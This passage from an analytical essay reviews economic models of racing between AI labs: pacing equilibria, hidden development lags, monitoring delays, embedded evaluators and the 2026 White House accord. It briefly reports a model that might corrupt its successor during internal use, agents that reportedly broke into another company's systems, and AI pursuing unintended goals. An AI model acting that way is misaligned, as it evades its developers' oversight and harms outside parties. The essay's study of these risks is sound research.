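Tan discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) with a similar result, in which cooperation can be stable if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their model describes the time before a race begins, whereas his players are already racing and assume that the rival will accelerate.

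The theory of preemption offers some support for that expectation, but only if the smallest head start wins the whole prize and deployment can't be undone. Suppose both players believe that V will eventually pass 20, the point at which deployment is worthwhile despite the risk. Each wants to deploy just before the other, which pushes deployment earlier and earlier, until V is only 10. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, a small head start produces only a small lead, which the rival can see and close.

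Frontier AI so far looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model in this respect, since labs often lose the lead and still earn revenue afterwards. Tan's model would fit better if a future system gave its owner a permanent advantage. Labs that expect such a system might behave like Tan's players well before anyone builds it.

### Costly development and additional labs

Development is free for the labs in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which may bias it towards racing. Suppose instead that full-speed development costs a fifth of a lab's profit and half-speed development costs a tenth. At a hazard of 0.3, the value of racing then falls from 0.435 to 0.348 and the value of pacing from 0.4 to 0.36, so pacing becomes better. The cutoffs drop from 0.5 and 1 to about 0.22 and 0.67.

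A lab saves this money only if its costs fall when it slows down. If it has already bought its chips or signed a long contract for computing power, most of the cost remains, and the chips lose value while it waits. A lab with large debts might also fail during a long pause. The model excludes this danger because profits are always positive and no firm leaves the market. Development costs therefore give a lab a reason to slow down before it commits to a data centre, but may give it little reason to do so afterwards.

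Assuming only two labs probably makes restraint look easier than it is. A leader's slowdown reduces the danger only if no other lab is at the frontier. If two labs slow down and a third races past them, the third determines the risk for everyone, and the other two give up growth without gaining safety unless their restraint changes what the third does. Tan's result is less sensitive to the number of labs. He argues that the loss from a disaster still cancels out when any two of them compare leading with following.

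### When labs choose their own safety spending

The safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model rises at the same speed, g, whatever the labs do. If they could pay to speed it up, each might wait for the other to pay. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the value of pacing from 0.4 to about 0.417, a gain of two months' profit for each lab. If the improvement cost three months' profit, neither lab would buy it alone, even though their combined gain would be four months' profit. A lab would have a stronger motive to pay if pacing were impossible without the increase in g.

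Models with competing labs often don't let the labs choose how much to put into safety. Gan fixes the share of computing power that each lab devotes to safety, because the labs in his model of the race care only about the final prize. They gain nothing from using computing power to serve customers, so if they could, they would move all of that power into safety.

When safety work becomes more productive in the model, the labs respond by going faster. If each unit of safety work achieves 25 percent more, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their old speed. But the labs raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the probability falls only to 66 percent.

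In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft about rival states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that this kind of response can outweigh the original improvement. In each period, a state can wait for more knowledge, deploy a safer version of a technology, or deploy a more capable but riskier one. Suppose the safer version has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, the riskier one has a 10 percent chance, and a state would choose the safer one. If research cuts the risk of the more capable version to 6 percent, the state may switch to it, tripling the chance of a disaster. Further research eventually makes the more capable version safer than the one the state used before. When enmity is high, improvements are more likely to reduce risk from the start, because hostile rivals tend to use the riskier version anyway.

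Stafford and colleagues also find that a lagging state can be cautious or reckless. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to win by cutting corners, it waits, and the shared risk is lower than in a close race. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners, and the risk falls if it catches up. Fudenberg and Koh's follower also races to catch up, but their model leaves out the reckless laggard, because the danger depends only on the frontier and a follower adds nothing to it while behind.

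Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, let firms choose between deploying a system early and testing it first. There are two periods, and the first firm to deploy gains a larger market share. If an early system proves unsafe, its owner bears part of the harm and withdraws it. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the market moves through three conditions:

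- At lower risk, the firms may deploy too early because neither wants to lose the first-mover advantage.
- At intermediate risk, too few firms deploy, compared with what would maximise their joint profit, because each would rather learn from the other's experience.
- At high risk, neither deploys early, which is also what they would choose together.

Danger can deter these firms because each bears the loss from harm its own system causes, so that loss doesn't cancel out as it does in Tan's comparison. Early deployment can also be one of two equilibria, with each firm deploying early only because it expects the other to. The model is better suited to failures that a firm can observe and reverse than to a catastrophe that ends the game.

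A bargain between developers can also raise safety spending. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) adds to Tan's model a voluntary fund, which the players finance from the gains of the race. The money speeds up safety research until the suicide region closes. In Tan's formulas, however, making a system safer also strengthens the incentive to deploy it. If p rises from 0.8 to 0.95 in the example with K = 40, the region shrinks from 10–20 to about 8.4–10.5. When the winner takes everything, the region disappears only if p reaches 1.

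Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact in which a laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, it holds only if the gap between the rivals is within a certain range. As in the pacing profile, the leader gives up some of its advantage in exchange for restraint.

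In some models, such as *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, firms choose safety but cannot build it up over time. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), players invest in both performance and safety, moving in a fixed order. Some regulations leave all the players better off, while others backfire.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) treats safety as a stock of knowledge that grows with the computing power a lab devotes to it. In the model, a regulator decides how one lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed, the lab puts 50 percent into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers, and it reaches the most advanced system in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. These figures are scenario assumptions, not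 estimates.

Moving computing power from customers to safety reduces the chance of catastrophe to 51 percent without delaying capability. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of normal service. The best plan devotes relatively more computing power to safety early, because knowledge gained then reduces the hazard in every later month. For the same loss of service, allowing the regulator to slow capability research as well would lower the chance of catastrophe by less than one percentage point.

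Unlike the labs in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lab in this position wouldn't have to choose between safety and its place in the race. But it would give up revenue for protection that its rivals would share. Gan's model has no rivals, only a rule that no advance may arrive more than 12 months late. So it can't show whether a competitor would match the lab's safety spending or use its own computing power to take the lab's customers.

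## What must firms know about one another to stop racing?

Each lab that paced in the last section had the advantage of seeing its rival's progress at once and knowing that its rival would respond sensibly. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* makes the same two assumptions in a simpler model, then drops them one at a time.

### How far two firms go when they can see each other

Each of the two firms advances at full speed until it stops for good, so its technology level equals the time it has spent in the race. The hazard depends on the more advanced firm's level, but only while a firm is still raising that level. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they earn profits forever from their technology.

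Suppose the market is worth 1 per period and a firm at level t_i, facing a rival at level t_j, earns a share of

exp(t_i) / [exp(t_i) + exp(t_j)].

Tied firms earn 0.5 each, and a firm one level ahead earns 0.73. Let the hazard be 0.1t when the leading firm is at level t.

A firm deciding whether to continue compares the growth rate of its profit with the hazard. Under this formula, that growth rate equals its rival's market share, because new customers can come only from the rival. A firm whose rival has stopped therefore continues until the hazard equals the rival's share.

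Tied firms have half the market each, and the hazard reaches 0.5 at level 5. If one firm stops there, the other gains nothing by continuing, so it stops too. Each firm can work out in advance that stopping at level 5 would end the race, so neither goes further.

Fudenberg and Koh describe this ceiling as the point where an imaginary firm would stop if it always thought its rival was about to stop. The firm keeps expecting to win customers, but its rival keeps up and the firm's market share stays at one half. It stops only when the danger outweighs the gain it wrongly expects.

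The race also has a minimum stopping level, which Fudenberg and Koh call a monopolist's stopping point. Even if its rival never left level 0, a firm would continue until 0.1t = 1/(1 + exp(t)), at a level of about 1.6. A rival that has made some progress has more customers to lose, so the last firm in the race has at least as much reason to continue.

The chance of a disaster by the time the leader reaches level t is 1 − exp(−0.05t²), which is 12 percent at the floor and 71 percent at the ceiling. Where the firms stop between those levels depends on other details, such as how patient they are. The table assumes a discount rate of 0.1 per period.

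| | Levels at which the firms stop | Chance of disaster | Payoff to first firm to stop | Payoff to the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both stop at the start** | 0 and 0 | 0% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| **One stops at the start** | 0 and 1.6 | 12% | 1.7 | 7.2 |
| **Equilibrium with a known first stopper** | 2.9 and 3.5 | 46% | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| **Both go to the ceiling** | 5 and 5 | 71% | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Racing side by side gains these firms nothing, because the market has a fixed size. They would do best if both stopped at the start. But if one stops, the other can continue alone and take 84 percent of the market, so they can't sustain that outcome even though each sees everything the other does.

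In the equilibrium shown, both firms know which of them will stop first. The firm that stops first picks its best stopping point, given how far the other will then go. Going to the ceiling together isn't an equilibrium at this discount rate, because either firm would rather stop at 2.9 and let the other go on to 3.5. In other markets, the firms stop together at the ceiling.

Fiercer competition raises the ceiling. If customers responded twice as strongly to differences in technology, the ceiling would double to 10 and the floor would fall to about 1.3.

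All this assumes that the hazard ends when the firms stop. If it instead stayed permanently at the level it had reached, stopping would only prevent it from rising further. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm would then compare its profit growth with the loss from continuing, λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the hazard, λ′ is the rate at which it rises with technology, and r is the discount rate. With λ′ and r both at 0.1, this loss is 0.5 when the hazard is 0.1, but only 0.17 when the hazard is 0.5. Firms that already face a high hazard race for longer because they have little expected future profit to lose.

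The ceiling also depends on firms being unable to restart once they stop. If they could restart, the threat to resume racing could support an agreement to stop early, but it could also keep both firms racing past the ceiling.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with profits of the same exponential form as in the pacing model. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 per period, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25. The discount rate is 0.1, and the hazard is 1 per period while either firm is advancing. If each firm learned of the other's stop instantly, both would stop immediately.

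The value of each course of action, as a multiple of current profit, is:

- **Both stop now:** 1/0.1 = 10.
- **Both race for ever:** 1/(0.1 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 1.18.
- **One stops and its rival never finds out:** 1/(0.1 + 1 + 0.25) = 0.74.

A firm that stops first stays in danger and loses customers until its rival learns that it has stopped and stops too. The shorter the firm expects this delay to be, the closer the value of stopping first is to 10. When the delay averages 15 periods, stopping first and racing forever are equally good. When the average is longer, racing forever is an equilibrium in which a disaster is certain.

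With a delay of fifteen periods and an average time to disaster of one period, the news has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving before the disaster. Stopping first can still be worthwhile because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as an endless race.

When the delay is shorter than 15 periods, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. But each would prefer to stop second, because a firm earns more while its rival is stopped, so they may hold out against each other as in a war of attrition. The reward for holding out is the extra profit a firm earns before it learns that its rival has stopped. This reward shrinks as the delay gets shorter, but the danger to both firms from holding out does not. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when the delay is short enough, the expected distance by which firms overshoot the ceiling falls roughly in proportion to the delay.

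### When a firm doubts that its rival will ever stop

A firm may also worry that its rival isn't rational. In the last version of *Racing to Ruin*, each firm might be a "crazy" type that never stops. In AI, such a firm might be a lab whose managers dismiss the danger.

Suppose that each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational (odds of 0.09), with the same profits and hazard as before. If both firms agree to stop today, a rational firm can keep to the agreement or keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Without an agreement, it can stop first and hope that its rival follows, or race forever. The table shows what each choice is worth.

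| Average delay in news | Stop as agreed | Race until there is proof | Stop first, with no agreement | Race for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4 periods** | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| **1 period** | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| **Half a period** | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

A rational firm keeps the agreement when the delay is four periods. A disaster would probably come before a firm that waited for proof could get it. Racing forever is also an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to race has no reason to stop.

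If the delay is cut to one period, the agreement no longer holds. Proof now comes soon enough that each firm would rather wait for it, but if both wait, neither gets it. Stopping first still isn't worth the risk, so in every equilibrium both firms race until a disaster occurs.

When the delay is half a period, the agreement still fails, but firms learn of each other's actions soon enough that stopping first is slightly better than racing for ever, so perpetual racing by everyone is no longer an equilibrium. With these numbers, the agreement breaks down once the delay falls below about 2.3 periods, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only below about 0.56. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore leave the firms worse off than no improvement.

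Even if news is delayed by only half a period, two rational firms could still race forever with a probability of up to 90 percent. More trust helps a great deal. If each firm believed there was a 20 percent chance that its rival was rational, the agreement would hold at all three delays, and at half a period the probability that two rational firms race forever would be at most about 12 percent. Fast news can't fully replace trust, because if each firm put the chance that its rival was rational below about 5 percent, they would race to disaster even with instant news.

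Firms in this example need little trust in each other to stop racing because the danger is extreme. With a smaller hazard, racing would be worth more, and a firm would need more confidence in its rival before it risked stopping first.

### How long can a lab hide its progress?

Stopping forever is drastic, and a lab might cheat on a milder agreement by secretly developing faster. Fudenberg and Koh study this possibility in a version of the pacing model from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. A lab's internal AI model stays hidden for a fixed lag, L, after which the lab deploys it. Deployment starts to bring in profits, adds to the danger and reveals the lab's progress.

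Suppose both labs are pacing and one starts to race in secret. Its rival doesn't notice until the first model built at the faster pace comes out. The rival then races too, but the results also take L to reach the market. For a further period of length L, the cheating lab's deployed models therefore keep improving faster than its rival's.

Take the last section's example again, with profit effects of α = 2 and β = 1, a discount rate of r = 3 and a safety speed of g = 0.5. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safety threshold, the value of cheating, counted from the release of the first faster model, has two parts:

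- Until the rival's response reaches the market, the cheat's profit grows at a rate of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Discounting and the hazard together reduce its value at a rate of 3 + 0.9 = 3.9, so on balance the value of each moment's profit falls at a rate of 2.4.
- After that, both labs race. Profit grows at a rate of only 2 − 1 = 1, and its value falls at a rate of 2.9.

The total is

B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9.

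Setting this equal to 0.4, the value of pacing, gives e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, so L is about 0.61. If a period is ten years, as before, firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about six years. With a lag that long, a firm that cheated could build a lead equal to three years of full-speed development before its rival began to respond.

Labs are unlikely to keep a model hidden for anywhere near six years, but that limit assumes a hazard of 9 percent a year and is much shorter at lower hazards. The longest lag at which pacing can be an equilibrium is about ten and a half months at a hazard of 6 percent, and about two months at 5.2 percent. At 5 percent, the lower cutoff in the last section, any lag rules pacing out. At or above the upper cutoff of 10 percent, pacing can be an equilibrium however long the lag.

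A shorter lag makes pacing possible in more cases but doesn't guarantee that the labs will choose it. Fudenberg and Koh show that, at every lag, it is also an equilibrium for both labs to race.

Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that a hidden AI model is harmless until its developer deploys it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, for example if the model tries to corrupt its successor. Adding this danger to Fudenberg and Koh's model would make cheating less attractive, since the cheating lab would be at risk too. But a secret race could then cause a disaster before the other lab knew the race had begun.

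### Why did information make static races more dangerous?

Static race models seem to contradict these results. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is always safest when no team knows anything about capabilities.

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the single choice of that model but allow luck to affect who wins. As before, a state's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety level. With two states, state i wins with probability

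exp(m k_i) / [exp(m k_i) + exp(m k_j)],

where m measures how decisive a lead is. If m is 1, a performance lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time. If m is 6, it wins 65 percent of the time, and if m is 50, it wins 99 percent of the time.

Making capabilities public can raise or lower the danger, because states that discover they are close cut safety to win, while states that discover they are far apart take more care. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when the race is highly decisive, public knowledge is more dangerous than each state knowing only its own capability. When luck matters more, cutting safety helps a state less, even in a close race, and public knowledge is safer. In one of their illustrations, the switch comes at m = 6.

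Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War examples. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the US Air Force believed that the United States was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States also sped up its satellite programme after the launch of Sputnik showed that the Soviet programme was further along than it had thought. It launched its own satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these examples to show how the model works, so the examples don't test it.

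In the static models, a state learns how capable its rival is before it makes its only choice, so it can never respond to what the rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm needs to see what its rival is doing early enough to respond. A firm loses less by slowing down if its rival will see this and slow down too, and it gains less by breaking away if its rival will see that and speed up.

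Learning that a rival is close behind can therefore have opposite effects on the leader. The leader takes less care in a highly decisive static race but becomes more willing to wait in the pacing model. For AI, the static result would matter more if labs expected one release to settle the race, because they would have no later chance to respond.

Labs might be able to sustain an agreed speed without the risks of publishing how capable their models are, by letting an outsider confirm that each is keeping to the agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's deployment-lag model, labs can sustain pacing if each develops at the speed of safety unless there is evidence that the other has not. A lab could follow that rule if a trusted outsider told it only whether the other had kept to the agreement.

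### What embedded evaluators have changed so far

In September 2026, lab leaders proposed embedded evaluators as the first step towards pacing the frontier. These are outside experts with access similar to an employee's, who can follow a model's training, testing and deployment from inside the company. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that such evaluators could shorten or remove the lag between internal development and public knowledge of it. They cite METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, as an example.

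Previously, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research points out that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in embedded evaluation. But in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo also warns that these evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

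Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic funds this work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

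On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. It was also working with SecureBio as an evaluator and was in early talks with several other organisations.

OpenAI moved more slowly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI said the agreements met its commitments under the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible.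 The accord calls only for an independent external auditor or evaluator.

Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report, describes how OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them.

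These arrangements give evaluators more information, but pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's models depends on what a lab's rivals know and how soon they learn it. Anthropic says it aims to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but it lists commercially sensitive details, such as information about computing power and training, among the things it can't share publicly. Those details would best show a rival whether Anthropic was speeding up. A published risk assessment might reveal something about speed, but one that came out months later could be too late to sustain pacing when the hazard is only just high enough to support it.

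Evaluators could also affect how much the labs trust one another. An evaluator that saw managers delay a model because of a safety problem could tell other labs that the lab does sometimes stop. That might help more than faster news alone, because the agreement in the trust example broke down quickly when the news improved but trust didn't. Evaluators would also have to be free to report that a lab doesn't stop, or their reassurance would mean little. Tom's Guide notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

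METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each lab whether the other was keeping to an agreed speed, without revealing trade secrets. The labs would have to agree on a speed and a way to measure it, and allow METR to report any breach promptly. Even then, neither would know whether a third developer was racing ahead in secret.

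## How do more rivals or a common rule change the speed and danger of the race?

Fudenberg and Koh's models have only two firms, so they can't show how a third lab, or a rule binding every lab, would affect the race. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* addresses both questions and measures the motives that make labs hurry, but labs in its model still can't adjust their research shares during the race.

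### From computing power to danger

The model covers a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In between, a lab's capability, F, rises from 0 to 1. Each lab puts 5 percent of its computing power into safety research and chooses a share x for capability research. Customers get the rest. Capability grows at the rate

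φ(F) × √(xK).

Here K is the lab's computing power, which doubles every six months, and φ(F) is research productivity, which rises tenfold over the period because better AI helps with the research. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff only from 18 months to 22. Speed depends on the square root of the computing power used for research, so half the computing power still gives 71 percent of the speed. A slower lab also has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

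Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, at a steady 0.086 a month. The hazard at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

The first term, h(F), is *state hazard*, the danger of having a system of that capability in use. The second is *step hazard*, the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. A year of safety research cuts both to about 36 percent of what they would otherwise be. If a lab pauses, step hazard stops, but state hazard continues and falls only as knowledge grows.

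Slower development therefore gives labs more knowledge at each level of capability but exposes everyone to each level for longer. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay the *value of a month*. In an 18-month race, it is 0.083. If every lab took a month longer, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 73 percent.

### The racing hurdle

Suppose three labs are competing, and each will own a business worth 1 if no catastrophe occurs. One will also win commercial leadership, worth another 3. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by 1.08, so a lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other wins 55 percent of the time. A catastrophe at any lab leaves all three with nothing.

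Consider a lab that is level with its rivals and could finish a month later:

- **Discounting** costs it 0.25 percent of its expected payoff.
- **The contest** costs it another 2.5 percent, because its chance of winning falls by about 1.7 percentage points.

In return, the lab makes its own system safer, but that system accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard. The value of a month must therefore be at least 3 × 2.75 = 8.25 percent before the lab will wait. Gan calls this the *racing hurdle*. For N labs it equals

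r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ (0.075 here) measures how strongly a head start affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake, here one half. The first term, 0.25 percent, is discounting. The next, 0.5 percent, is what Gan calls the hazard externality: when one lab waits, its two rivals become safer too, but it ignores their benefit. The contest adds the remaining 7.5 percent.

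If a rule sets the same share for every lab, a delay lowers the danger from all three systems without changing any lab's odds. The hurdle is then only 0.25 percent. The table shows the results, and the 37 months is calculated from Gan's formula.

| | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three labs race** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **A head start earns nothing** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
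| **Each lab counts all the danger it creates** | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| **Common rule, at most 12 months' delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff, which leaves out benefits to customers and harm to the public. Under this rule, the chance of catastrophe (5.8 percent before rounding) would fall to 4.1 percent if every lab also raised its safety share to 25 percent.

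The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on whether the contest is removed before or after labs count all the danger they create. Removing it first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, while removing it second closes only the last 39 percent. Gan averages the two figures to get 65 percent. The contest and labs' disregard for some of the danger reinforce each other, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the benefit of waiting gives three times as much relative weight to anything it gains from speed.

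### How much rests on the assumptions

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 50 percent research share is also an assumption, because Gan chose κ so that racing labs would settle on exactly that share. The model therefore isn't evidence that competition makes real labs devote half their computing power to research. If κ were half as large, the model's labs would devote 8 percent to research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent.

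Gan also tries a starting danger of 25 percent. The common rule then lowers it to 3.8 percent, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69, and the contest's average contribution falls to 44 percent. When the starting danger is below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality alone push labs past a 50 percent research share, so no value of κ fits.

No value of κ fits a takeoff shorter than about 13 months either. When the same total danger falls within fewer months, each month is more dangerous, and finishing quickly avoids more of the danger. In a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals put 50 percent of their computing power into research would do better either by almost stopping or by racing as fast as it could. This gap is serious because the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for the takeoff's length run from 9 to 18 months. If Gan keeps κ at 0.075 instead of refitting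 it, labs in a nine-month takeoff put 95 percent of their computing power into research.

The benefits of the common rule depend on a very long wait. Under Gan's formulas, labs would spend about 64 of the 69 months in the lower half of the capability scale, yet learn about safety as quickly as they would with more advanced systems. By the end, they would have learned enough to make a given system about 80 times less dangerous than it would be at the end of an 18-month race. If researchers need advanced AI to learn how to control it, waiting would reduce the danger much less.

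The labs' computing power would also have to keep doubling throughout, growing about 2,900-fold. Without any growth, the takeoff would last 76 years at a research share of 0.06 percent, and the labs would presumably choose a larger share. The labs might have less reason to buy so many chips once they had stopped racing, but in the model they buy them anyway.

### Adding labs

Each additional lab raises the racing hurdle in Gan's main version.

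| Labs | Racing hurdle | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| **3** | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **4** | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

With four labs, research and safety take up all the computing power and customers get none. A real lab would need revenue to pay for its chips, so this result is probably too extreme.

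In this version, the industry's hazard is the average across labs, so an extra lab adds danger only by changing how the labs behave. Gan also considers a version in which every lab adds a fixed amount of hazard. The hurdle then peaks at three labs, because a lab with many rivals is unlikely to win even with a head start. With five labs, each can race less hard than it would with three, but total risk still rises because there are more dangerous systems.

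Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found more danger with more firms, but their model divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms. In Gan's model, each lab brings its own chips, so going from three labs to two removes a third of the industry's computing power. The fall from 75 to 53 percent therefore describes the effect of a lab closing down. A merger could have a quite different effect, because the larger lab would keep using those chips and could develop faster.

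### If every lab published its findings

If all the labs in the model publish their capability research immediately, they slow to the same pace as under the common rule. No lab can get ahead, so none gains a competitive advantage by moving faster. Each advance also moves all the labs forward together, so each lab bears the full hazard that its research adds.

Rivals can use the findings to catch up, whereas the test scores published in the static models only show them how far behind they are.

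Gan presents the result as an ideal case, since real releases are late and incomplete. If a lab published three months late and used the delay to finish three months early, its chance of winning would rise from 33 to 39 percent. Each lab would want that advantage, so openness would also need an enforceable rule. Published findings would reach foreign developers too. Gan interprets the hazard as AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, so the calculation leaves out people who might misuse the published research.

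### When only one lab holds back

If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the common rule would achieve. The table gives the payoffs under Gan's formulas, as multiples of the value of the business each lab would own without the prize.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to lab A | Payoff to each rival |
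|---|---|---|---|
| **All race** | 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Only A holds back** | 57% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| **All follow the common rule** | 6% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| **Only A breaks the rule, using 5%** | 19% | 2.7 | 0.8 |

If A alone holds back, its chance of winning drops from a third to about 1 percent, which harms its own prospects and improves its rivals'. All three would gain from the common rule, but each could gain even more by breaking it. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't last.

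The value of A slowing down depends mostly on how its rivals respond. If they kept research at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would be about 61 percent. If they sped up as much as they could, it would be about 68 percent, and if they matched A, it would be 6 percent.

If A slows down slightly, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. A's restraint makes each rival more likely to win. If the prize is large, a rival's expected payoff is then so high that a further head start adds relatively little, so the rival slows down to protect that payoff. If the prize is small, a rival speeds up, because a head start improves its chances more now that A is less of a threat. With three labs, the dividing line is a prize of 3, exactly the value in Gan's baseline. With four labs it is 8, and with two labs the rival slows down whatever the size of the prize.

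These are responses to a choice that A makes once and for all. A lab that broke the common rule by using 5 percent would take 33 months to finish, which might give its rivals time to notice and speed up. The prospect of that response could deter the lab, much as it sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a lone lab that stops while others race removes no danger in their model, whereas in Gan's it removes its own share of the danger.

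Foreign rivals also complicate a domestic rule. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a country whose AI is six months behind and which gets 81 percent of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. The leader could therefore easily lose its lead under a rule that added 51 months to its takeoff. Some domestic rules, such as a monthly ceiling on risk, make the leader's own AI safer but raise the global danger. They do so because most of the delay they cause comes late in the takeoff, when a racing follower can catch up at a high level of capability.

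The two countries could agree to pause together, but computing power would keep growing, so the longer the pause lasted, the faster a country that cheated could advance. In Gan's example, monitoring can sustain an agreement for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start.

### The White House accord

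On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Gan points out that it contains no penalties and doesn't mention how fast the labs develop AI.

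In the model, the accord does not change the racing hurdle. Audits could still reduce danger by making labs take more care. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent and kept its research share at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 46 percent. But the labs again respond to safer systems by going faster, raising their research share to 75 percent, so the chance falls only to 54 percent. This too would leave no computing power for customers, so labs that needed revenue might speed up less.

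Governments could also change the cost of safety and speed. Gan cites a 2023 working paper by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, which studies the price of computing power and subsidies for safety. In Gan's model, labs pay nothing for computing power, so the model can't show how they would react to higher chip prices.

The administration has since set up a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December, officials met the signatories and agreed on the first deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

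- **By 31 December 2026:** each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces how it will introduce its controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** minimum standards for those controls are in place, and each company aims to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

None of the deadlines limits research or training. The companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). They could use such a forum to discuss a common speed, but American competition law may prevent this.

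### Should rivals be allowed to agree on a speed?

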